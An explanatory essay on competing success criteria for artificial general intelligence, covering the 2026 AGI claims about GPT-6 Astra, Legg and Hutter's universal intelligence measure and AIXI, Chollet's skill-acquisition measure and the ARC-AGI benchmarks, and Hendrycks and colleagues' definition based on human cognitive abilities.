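# Defining success for general intelligence, and approximating it with modules or simulations

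## What it means to set a success criterion for general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, a machine with broad mental ability at about the human level. Several AI companies have made it their stated goal, and a small research community was pursuing it before most of those companies existed. People who use the term tend to agree on little beyond this rough definition. Deciding whether a given machine has reached AGI therefore requires a success criterion, a stated condition that counts as reaching it. Researchers have proposed many criteria, which differ so much that a machine may have met one years ago and still be far from meeting another.

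### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, and left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He did not tie the claim to any test. The technology writer M.G. Siegler quotes a report of the same briefing in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in the company's contract with Microsoft, and that it was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He was even less precise about the date in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*,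 recorded before the launch, where he said he thought the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold.

Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI had used to train Astra, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived", without defining the term. The Next Web, in *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), pointed out that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and stood to sell it many more processors. These interests gave Huang a motive to make the claim but don't show whether it is true. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus challenged the claim itself, replying within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*.

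Huang had done better in March, when his claim that AGI was already here was tied to a specific criterion. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'*, reported that the criterion was an AI that builds a business worth $1 billion. An AI might do that with one lucky app and still be unable to do most jobs, so it is a poor criterion for generality, but people can at least check whether it has been met.

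Brockman's case differs a little because The Next Web reports that he was using OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans". If so, he had a definition of sorts, but still no test. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asks which humans the phrase refers to, smarter at what, and with which tools. Until someone answers those questions, no result could count against the claim.

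In *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the AGI Society, a research association with its own conference and journal, tried to supply the missing step by comparing Astra's public results with the varied tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. Alan Turing's imitation game tests whether a machine can converse like a person. Steve Wozniak's coffee test requires it to enter an unfamiliar kitchen and make coffee, and Nils Nilsson's employment test requires it to do the jobs that people do for pay. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage listed ten very different tasks and said that success on eight would be strong evidence of generality.

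Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests operating a computer, but only 41.4% on AutomationBench. The society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, which assesses whether a machine can originate something its designers cannot explain. Nobody had tested Astra directly on some of the other proposed dimensions. The society concludes that none of these measures is generally accepted as a test for AGI. A comparison like this can therefore show where evidence is plentiful and where it is missing, but not whether a system is generally intelligent.

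The society also made the point that abilities spread across several systems are not abilities of any one of them. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. By OpenAI's account, a different internal model, more capable than Astra, had produced the proof, and Astra was used to formalise and verify it. When the society wrote, the proof was still subject to independent scrutiny. A laboratory could own a theorem prover, a driving system and a chatbot, and so have a long list of things that "AI can do", without any of those systems being general.

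A success criterion for general intelligence is incomplete unless it specifies which machine it applies to, and what counts as one machine is disputable because engineers can wire several together. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), recommends testing the whole system, including its built-in tools and modules, because the trained model inside is getting harder to isolate and is not what people use anyway. The paper concedes that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on its harness, the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. The harness can greatly affect scores. On the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

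### What the term was for

Burnell and colleagues trace the phrase "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can be used in essentially any operation that would otherwise need a human mind. In 2001 Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, independently came up with the same phrase as a title for a book that Ben Goertzel was preparing. The book describes AGI as having a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, and the ability to learn to solve problems that the system did not know about when it was built. Its criterion is therefore whether a system can handle unforeseen problems, rather than whether it can take a person's place.

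Both were reacting against the AI of their day, which mostly did one thing. The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that the term caught on among researchers who thought their colleagues had lost sight of the original goal of broadly capable, humanlike machines. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers it as a pejorative that divided the field into people doing the real work and people wasting their time on games. Some of the supposedly frivolous work later helped the field advance.

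The meaning of AGI has since changed. Mitchell notes that common definitions dropped physical tasks after robots kept failing at laundry and doorknobs, and that AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, then of whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. The standard has also risen. In Musser (2026), *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google complains that many people who say AGI now mean artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that far surpasses humans across virtually all domains. The pioneers expected ASI to follow AGI but did not confuse the two. Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point".

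### Distinctions the definitions turn on

People arguing about Astra often confuse a criterion with a proxy. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for the criterion, such as a benchmark score, and a machine can meet it without meeting the criterion. ARC Prize distinguishes the two in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its benchmark consists of small, unfamiliar games without instructions. ARC Prize expects a future AGI to be able to solve these games, which makes success necessary. But it also said at the benchmark's launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and closed goals and the world does not. Failure on such a proxy is therefore good evidence that a machine is not AGI, while success mostly removes one reason to doubt that it is.

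A bad proxy can do harm. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* compares it to measuring happiness by how many times a person smiles per day, which would leave us understanding happiness less well than before. The comparison is sound, but declining to measure also causes problems, and September's announcements are an example. Turing proposed his game in 1950 because arguments over the word "intelligent" were getting nowhere. It is probably best to use several proxies while remembering the criterion they stand in for. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that the "G" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test.

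Generality is the breadth of tasks a system can do or learn, as distinct from how well it does each. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models, programs that learned to predict the next word of a text, were broad but rather bad at nearly everything. Agüera y Arcas takes breadth alone as the criterion, and Musser reports his view that "we got AGI when we started to have language". In 2023 he and Peter Norvig argued that AGI was already here, since the models of the time could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Others also require a level of performance. Google DeepMind's 2023 scheme grades systems from "emerging" to "superhuman" and separately sorts them into narrow and general, though Scientific American observed that it does not specify how many tasks make a system general.

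Some arguments about the criterion concern level of ability, and others concern breadth. Forrester's objection to Marcus is about level, since he thinks several of Marcus's ten tasks describe something closer to superintelligence. Walsh's argument is about gaps in breadth. He is confident that an eight-year-old can do some trivial things that Astra cannot, and he may well be right, because today's systems are far above human level in some areas and below it in others. Whether such gaps matter depends on whether the criterion allows any.

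Doing a task is also different from learning it. One machine might arrive able to do every office job that exists today but unable to learn a new one. Another might arrive knowing almost nothing but master any job within a month. The first seems to fit Gubrud's definition better, while the second clearly fits the 2007 book's better. People who judge AI by its output will be impressed by current systems. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, is not impressed, or not in the relevant way. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than a human and would still learn and reason much better.

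The remaining distinction is between what a system achieves and how it achieves it. Burnell and colleagues test only what it achieves, which lets them compare machines of any design. Brockman similarly focuses on results when a Stratechery interviewer asks whether AGI needs a model that keeps learning, rather than one that writes notes to itself. He replies that where the memory sits is a detail, and that what matters is whether the system learns from its user and adapts. Under such a criterion, an assembly of specialised parts, a computer copy of a brain or a very good imitation of human behaviour would qualify if it achieved the required results.

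In 1980 the philosopher John Searle made famous the objection that a program might produce all the right answers and understand nothing. No behavioural test can answer this objection, and people who want a measurable target generally set it aside. But knowing how a system produces its answers helps to predict how it will perform next, even when the success criterion ignores mechanism. Mitchell worries that a machine's bar exam score cannot distinguish a system that repeats its training data from one that reasons flexibly, and only the flexible system is likely to cope with unfamiliar cases.

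### A map of the definitions

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) think that much of the dispute over AGI stems from terminology more than evidence. They sort the terms along two axes. The first is whether a machine must already be able to do tasks or be able to learn them. The second is the scope of those tasks: anything, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do.

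They discuss Nilsson's test; OpenAI's charter, whose standard is outperforming humans at most economically valuable work; a 2007 definition by Legg and Marcus Hutter; a 2025 definition by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues; and remarks by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. The definitions can be grouped roughly as follows.

| Scope | The machine must learn it | The machine must do it |
|---|---|---|
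| Anything | Hassabis: learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data | Legg and Hutter: achieve goals across all computable environments |
| Anything important | Goldfeder and colleagues: adapt to beat humans at any human task, and to useful tasks beyond the human range | – |
| Anything humans can do | ARC Prize: acquire any human skill as efficiently as a human | Hendrycks and colleagues: match a well-educated adult's versatility and proficiency |
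| Anything important that humans can do | – | Nilsson: do the jobs people do for pay; OpenAI's charter |

The gap between the top of the table and the lower half is wider than it looks, because humans may not be very general. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human chess player, is good only by human standards, and that humans play chess badly compared with an ordinary computer program. Hassabis and Elon Musk replied that a brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time and memory. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that under real limits people can handle only a small fraction of possible problems. Both claims can be true, because the reply assumes unlimited resources, while people have only a lifetime to learn. Anyone defining general intelligence therefore needs to specify what limits on time and memory they assume.

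They also ask that any definition be feasible, consistent and assessable, and they criticise human-centred definitions as inconsistent for calling "general" what is only human. This seems their weakest objection, because a machine that could do everything people do would change the world whether or not we called it general. Assessability is harder to achieve, and their own proposal does not fully meet it, because they measure a machine by how fast it learns tasks that have "utility" but leave utility undefined. Anyone who puts "important" into a criterion has to explain who decides what is important, and Johnson makes the same complaint about "economically valuable".

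These choices directly affect predictions. Takeoff is the period between a chosen lower level of AI capability and a chosen higher one. Its length depends on both choices, so one person can call a takeoff fast and another can call it slow even if they expect exactly the same events. The date when AGI arrives also depends on the criterion. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig said in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, Brockman put its arrival at about September 2026, and Walsh doubted that it had arrived at all. They could hold these views while agreeing on every score Astra ever got. A survey that averages such answers is averaging the dates of different events. A forecaster who predicts AGI by 2030 without naming a criterion can wait until 2030 and choose one that makes the forecast true.

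## General intelligence as the ability to learn any task

In the 2000s, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined general intelligence with a formula, so any later change to the criterion would be easy to notice. Their definition has the widest scope anyone has proposed, covering every task that a computer program could set. Under this definition, a machine is generally intelligent to the extent that it can learn to handle unfamiliar tasks, and the human level is at most one point on the scale.

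### The Legg-Hutter measure

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) condensed psychologists' definitions of intelligence into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then asked whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The adult can do more, but partly because of experience. The child can eventually learn almost anything, but so can a program that tries every possible answer. Legg and Hutter concluded that intelligence is the ability to learn and adapt as quickly as the problem allows.

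To make this exact, they picture an agent and an environment taking turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1. The reward takes the place of instructions, since many agents have no language. In one of their examples a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player notices after a while and switches. An agent's score is

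Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, a rule that picks the next action from everything that has happened so far. Each μ is an environment, and the sum runs over every environment that a program can generate, including those that involve chance. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment over all time. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1, which keeps the total finite. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces it. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight in the sum.

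Some weighting is unavoidable because infinitely many environments cannot all have the same positive weight. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well under these weights, and Legg and Hutter think expecting them is part of being intelligent.

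The weights can decide which of two agents comes out ahead. Suppose there were only three environments, with unrealistically short programs:

| Environment | K in bits | Weight | Agent A's expected reward | Agent B's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a coin that always lands heads | 2 | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Find the way out of a maze | 4 | 1/16 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Win a card game | 5 | 1/32 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

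Agent B explores a lot. This helps in the maze and the card game but hurts with the coin, where B keeps guessing tails half the time. B's rewards add up to 2.3, against A's 1.2. After weighting, though, A's total is about 0.241 (0.225 + 0.0125 + 0.003) and B's is about 0.209 (0.125 + 0.056 + 0.028). A wins because it does well in the simplest environment, which has more than twice the weight of the other two combined.

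The formula ranks agents but doesn't specify which score counts as AGI, so on its own it is not a success criterion. Nobody knows what a human would score, either. A later paper by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, *From AGI to ASI* (2026), places human-level AGI partway along a continuum of machine intelligence that continues through superintelligence to a theoretical endpoint called Universal AI.

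### AIXI and its approximations

Hutter had described that endpoint, an agent called AIXI, in 2000, before the measure existed. Before its first move, AIXI gives every computable environment a probability in proportion to 2^(−K). After each observation, it lowers the probability of environments that made the observation unlikely and raises the probability of the others. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward over its whole future, averaged over all the environments. AIXI gets the highest possible score on the measure if program length is counted the same way for both.

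No computer can run the agent. To find K(μ), a program would have to check whether any shorter program reproduces μ. Some of those programs run for ever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) points out that the measure has the same problem, so nobody can calculate an exact score for a real system. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) suggests replacing K with a quantity that also counts running time, so that a short program that takes very long to run no longer counts as simple.

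Hutter's own approximation, AIXItl, considers only programs of at most l bits and runs each for at most t steps per move. A computer could run it in principle, but each move takes on the order of t × 2^l steps, and 2^l is about 10^30 when l is only 100.

Joel Veness and colleagues got a version of AIXI working on ordinary hardware in 2011. Their program, Monte Carlo AIXI, replaces the set of all programs with a much smaller family of models, which predict the next observation from the most recent observations and actions. It samples possible futures at random instead of searching them exhaustively. Without being given the rules, the same program learned noughts and crosses, a simplified poker, rock-paper-scissors against a predictable opponent, and a version of Pac-Man in which it could see only part of the maze. In Pac-Man it learned to find food and avoid ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts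 after eating a power pill. This is learning in Legg and Hutter's sense on a very small scale, but it is not universal, because the program can learn only patterns that its family of models can express.

### Rankings depend on the reference machine

A program's length depends on the programming language, so the formula needs a reference machine, a particular universal computer on which to count the bits. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter's earlier paper, argued in one sentence that changing the machine changes K by at most a constant, so one can pick a machine and fix it.

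But because K is in the exponent, a constant of 20 bits can change a weight by a factor of about a million. In the toy case, two bits are enough to reverse the ranking. On a machine with a built-in instruction for mazes, the maze might take 2 bits and the coin 4. B would then score 0.284 and A 0.109, although neither agent has changed.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that an agent's intelligence score can depend heavily on the choice of reference machine. For any reference machine, there is a second one such that an AIXI agent built on the second scores almost the minimum when measured on the first. And for any computable policy, even one that always does nothing, there is a reference machine on which it scores almost the maximum.

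Their construction starts from an arbitrary rule of behaviour. They choose a machine that gives high probability to a world that is normal while the agent follows the rule but gives zero reward for ever once the agent breaks it, an outcome they call hell. An AIXI built on that machine will follow the rule as long as it expects more than some tiny reward for doing so. It never discovers that there is no hell, because it would have to break the rule to find out. If the task is to predict bits and the rule gets only every third one right, this AIXI scores one third, while random guessing scores a half.

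A program that only predicts a sequence does not have this problem, because it receives the correct answer whatever it guesses, while an agent observes only the results of the actions it takes. A badly chosen machine therefore causes the predictor to make only a limited number of extra mistakes.

Defenders of the measure can reply that such machines are unnatural and that a sensible choice would exclude them. Legg and Hutter suggested choosing the universal machine with the fewest states, according to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014). Another idea is to require that the chosen machine and a reference machine can each imitate the other with a short translation program. Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the choice to the reference machine. Their figures also suggest that the requirement would still allow some of the unnatural machines. A machine that keeps AIXI following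 a rule until AIXI's expected reward falls below about a thousandth of the maximum needs only ten extra bits to run the original machine's programs. If the rule is simple, the translation in the other direction can be fairly short as well. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to derive a natural machine from how easily universal machines simulate one another, but the distribution he was looking for does not exist.

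One can instead repair the agent by making it explore more. Leike and Hutter discuss such an agent, which in the long run performs well on average whichever machine is used, but it has to take actions it expects to be very harmful or dangerous. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, though it may still serve as a gold standard. That seems fair, since the formula makes precise what "learn anything" could mean, while its dependence on the machine shows that a judgement about which environments matter has to come from outside the mathematics. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* in effect accepts this by proposing to measure complexity relative to what is already known about the world, so that environments like ours get more weight.

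Another of Leike and Hutter's results raises a different difficulty, which is that an agent could score very highly without learning anything. It would look up AIXI's first moves in a table with an entry for every possible history, though nobody could compile such a table. If the table covered enough moves, the rewards after it ran out would hardly affect the total, so the agent could get as close as one likes to AIXI's score.

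### Chollet's measure

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, proposed a definition in 2019 that rules out the table. He counts how efficiently a system acquires skill, given what it knew at the start and how much practice it had. Much simplified:

intelligence = average over tasks of (skill reached × difficulty of generalising) ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

The difficulty of generalising is how far the task departs from anything the system has already met. Suppose two systems start with 10 units of relevant knowledge and reach 80% at a game equally unfamiliar to both, with the difficulty set at 1. The first needs 10 units of practice, so it scores 0.8 ÷ (10 + 10), or 0.04. The second needs 390 units, so it scores 0.8 ÷ (10 + 390), or 0.002, a twentieth as much for the same final skill. The giant table scores almost nothing because all its skill was there at the start. Deep Blue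 does badly for the same reason. Legg and Hutter themselves remark that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers had rewritten it.

Chollet also narrows the scope from all computable environments to the kinds of task that people can learn, which makes it possible to build a test. Goldfeder and colleagues quote him as conceding that human intelligence is general only "in a limited sense".

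The denominator, prior knowledge and experience, is hard to measure. Chollet's full definition measures both by program length, so it has its own problems with Kolmogorov complexity. There is also a more practical problem: nobody knows how to measure the prior knowledge of a language model trained on much of the internet. Its training text may include something similar to almost any task a tester can think of. People also have priors, from evolution and childhood, that nobody can quantify. Test designers can partly avoid the problem by using tasks that need very little knowledge, so that priors matter less for both people and models.

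### The ARC-AGI benchmarks

The ARC-AGI benchmarks, the first of which Chollet released in 2019, attempt to measure the ability to learn new tasks. In each puzzle, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids showing a pattern before and after a change, and has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as objects, counting and symmetry, and memorising answers helps little because the rules differ from puzzle to puzzle. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* compares the format to Raven's Progressive Matrices, a reasoning test for people.

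Language models did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 for five years. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* recounts that OpenAI's o3-preview scored over 75% in December 2024. By Chollet's account, o3 cost about $30 per puzzle in an efficient setting and could cost $3,000 in a less efficient one. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Science News that there was nothing general about ARC: "It's so specific and weird." José Hernández-Orallo of the Universitat Politècnica de València thought the benchmark might partly test image recognition, because earlier language models could solve similar puzzles when testers described the grids in words. Another concern was that a system with enough computing power could generate all the possible answers and pick the one that fitted best.

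ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, keeps the format, but ARC Prize designed it to resist brute force. The best of 1,455 teams in the 2025 competition scored 24% (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*). The winner of the 2026 competition scored 91.25% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with turn-based games in which the player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to reach it. This is much closer to Legg and Hutter's picture of an agent in an unknown environment. At first the best available models did badly, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 both scoring below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. By the autumn the leading systems had nearly perfect scores. The figures below come from ARC Prize's *Results*, from its report on GPT-6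 Astra and, for the other models' scores in the standard harness, from Faisal.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, best result | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.9% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.5% | 49.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% | 70.3% |

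Results for smaller models give Recht some support. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scores 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. A system can therefore be very good at inferring rules from examples it is given and still do very poorly when it has to find the examples itself. This model's high scores on the grid puzzles were not a sign of general learning ability.

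Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 come from two ways of handling memory. In the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The other harness preserves its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long histories. ARC Prize tested Astra in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort. Its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard harness and never fell below 96.7% with preserved reasoning. Evidently Astra could work the games out, but lost many of them because it could not retain what it had worked out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With preserved reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past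 the first.

ARC Prize now reports both numbers. It keeps the standard harness so that it can compare companies on equal terms, and it expects an AGI to succeed under those conditions. One could argue that a test of learning should instead let models keep their thoughts between moves, as human players do. Whether the harness counts as part of the intelligence is a separate dispute.

ARC Prize measures experience by the number of actions taken, and uses the same measure to compare Astra with people. It tested about 500 members of the public and calculated the median number of actions for each level among the players who completed it. Leaving out those who gave up probably makes the median harder to beat. With its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected a gap in efficiency between people and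 machines to remain even after machines could finish the games. It found instead that a frontier model generally plays within the human range once it has understood a game.

Astra therefore does better than the typical person on the experience part of Chollet's denominator, at least within these games. The benchmark cannot measure the prior knowledge part. Astra had already received a vast amount of training, possibly including many similar games, and The Decoder complains that laboratories now tune their systems to ARC's particular logic. Such tuning should lower the score under Chollet's definition, because it counts as prior knowledge or practice, but it raises the score on the test. Keeping the test games hidden stops laboratories from training on the answers, but not from training on similar games.

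The competition entries show how much preparation can go into a high score. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on an open Chinese model that runs without internet access on one to four graphics processors. In the games, its agents try short batches of actions, write down rules they have confirmed and guesses they have ruled out, and save scripts for later use. The model's weights do not change in response to the test games, so these files hold everything learned during play. The system scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard and 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2's. Frieder credits many complementary design and training choices, including reinforcement learning for one entry in each competition. Faisal mentions a much lower ARC-AGI-2 score, 35.69%, from a model with only 76 million parameters trained from scratch. By Chollet's ratio,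 that result could be more impressive, given how little prior knowledge the model can have started with.

ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but, in line with its earlier warning about perfect scores, does not claim that Astra is AGI. It plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas rather than applying known ones.

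### Whether anything is general

Defining general intelligence as the ability to learn any task assumes that a general learner is possible. The best-known mathematical reason for doubt is the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Under the theorem, no learning or search method does better than any other when results are averaged over all possible problems, with every problem counting equally.

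A small example shows why. A program sees the first two bits of a three-bit sequence and guesses the third. Each opening pair can be followed by either 0 or 1, so any rule for guessing is right on exactly four of the eight possible sequences. A rule that guesses 1 after 1, 1 does no better than a rule that guesses 0. One rule can do better than another only if some sequences are more likely than others.

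Goldfeder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, use the theorem to argue against any definition that covers everything computable. They restate it in terms of energy: a system that concentrates a finite amount on a few tasks will outperform one that spreads the same amount over infinitely many, because each task's share shrinks towards zero. They call such definitions infeasible and give Legg and Hutter's as an example.

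The No Free Lunch theorem fails as an objection to Legg and Hutter because they give simple environments more weight, so an agent that expects simple patterns does better than one that doesn't. Defenders can add that our world appears to have a good deal of simple structure, since science would not work otherwise. But this defense holds only if the weights suit the world, which was the difficulty with the reference machine. No Free Lunch and Leike and Hutter's result point to the same weakness, which is that a learner can be good relative to some assumptions about which problems are likely, but not relative to all of them.

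The argument from energy is weaker because it assumes that a general system prepares for every task in advance. A learner can wait to see which tasks turn up and use its energy on those, as people do. Goldfeder and colleagues also fault Legg and Hutter for putting ability before adaptability. The criticism is only partly right, because an agent that learns slowly collects less reward along the way. The giant table of stored moves supports their criticism better.

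Their argument that humans are specialised does not depend on the theorem. They distinguish two senses in which people call humans general. The first is that an ordinary educated adult can do many different things, such as plan, move about, see and reason. The second is that humans can specialise in whatever they choose, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. Against the first, they cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find easy, such as walking, are hard for computers, while tasks people find hard, such as chess, are comparatively easy for computers. They argue that walking feels easy because we evolved to do it, and that our sense of which tasks are basic reflects our history more than the tasks themselves. Against the second, they point out that chess programs outplay Magnus Carlsen, and that bats can echolocate but people mostly cannot.

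Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk reply that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time and memory. Their reply depends on separating general intelligence from universal intelligence. They do not claim that people perform well in all computable environments, which universal intelligence would require. Goldfeder and colleagues deny that humans are general even in the weaker sense, and also doubt that brains are equivalent to Turing machines.

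People can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Ten yes-or-no inputs allow 1,024 possible situations, and so 2^1024 different rules for answering yes or no, a number with 309 digits. Almost none of these rules has a description much shorter than a full list of its answers, so nobody could learn them or would want to, and a machine could master them only by storing the list. Counting possible rules therefore shows that people are not universal, which Hassabis and Musk had already granted, but it is little evidence of whether people miss much that is worth learning. Chess is better evidence, because it has simple rules and good play is clearly possible, yet human ability levels off well below it. Hassabis and Musk could blame the limits on human time and memory, but a criterion that ignores those limits would also pass the program that tries every possible answer, which Legg and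 Hutter had good reason not to call intelligent.

Goldfeder and colleagues call their own target "superhuman adaptable intelligence", or SAI, meaning a system that can learn to beat humans at important tasks and pick up useful skills that humans lack. To get there, they favour specialised systems over a single system that does everything. They also expect help from internal models of the world and from self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from unlabelled data.

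Their use of learning speed as the measure is a good idea and brings them closer to Chollet than they seem to think, although they reject his definition along with the other human-centred ones. Their proposal also has some of the problems they find in other definitions. Which tasks count, and by how much, depends on the word "important", just as it depends on the choice of reference machine in Legg and Hutter's definition. They also don't say how fast a system must learn to qualify. And SAI is a more demanding target than most versions of AGI, because a machine that could learn every human job to a good professional standard, but no better, would not qualify.

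## General intelligence as the full set of human mental abilities

People are the only clear example of general intelligence, and psychologists have spent more than a century working out what human minds can do. Some researchers therefore define AGI by dividing human thinking into faculties, such as memory, reasoning and perception, and counting a machine as generally intelligent once it matches people on every one. This definition sets the human range as the target, so Goldfeder and colleagues' claim that humans are not really general is not an objection to it.

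### The well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. The paper turns this definition into tests using Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which most modern intelligence tests follow. The theory is based on factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of test scores that rise and fall together. For example, people who are good at repeating digits backwards tend to do well on other tests that involve holding something in mind for a few seconds, so psychologists infer that these tests draw on a shared ability, which they call working memory. CHC theory puts dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom, a smaller number of broad ones above them, and general intelligence at the top.

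The definition uses ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points, and a machine that scores all 100 points is an AGI. The table gives a sample task for each ability and the scores of two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Domain | Sample task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
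| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed flights and dates | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall what the user said yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Spot which flat shape cannot fold into a cube | 0 | 4 |
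| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech; say which note is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles with a mouse for 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5's weak spots are things most adults find easy. It got full marks for deduction but none for adaptation, which testers can measure with a card-sorting game where the player works out the rule from being told "right" or "wrong". Neither model could store anything new for the long term. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "amnesia", because the user has to explain everything again in each conversation.

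The definition describes tasks and, by design, has no fixed set of questions. Graders pick the best tests available and judge the results by hand. This makes it harder for a company to train its model on the answers, and the definition can outlast any particular benchmark. But two graders can give the same model different scores.

Anyone could therefore grade a newer model, but the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026. In October 2025 they had thought a score of 100% unlikely within a year, because models still invented facts and could not keep learning. Readers cannot check that forecast from the scores on the site.

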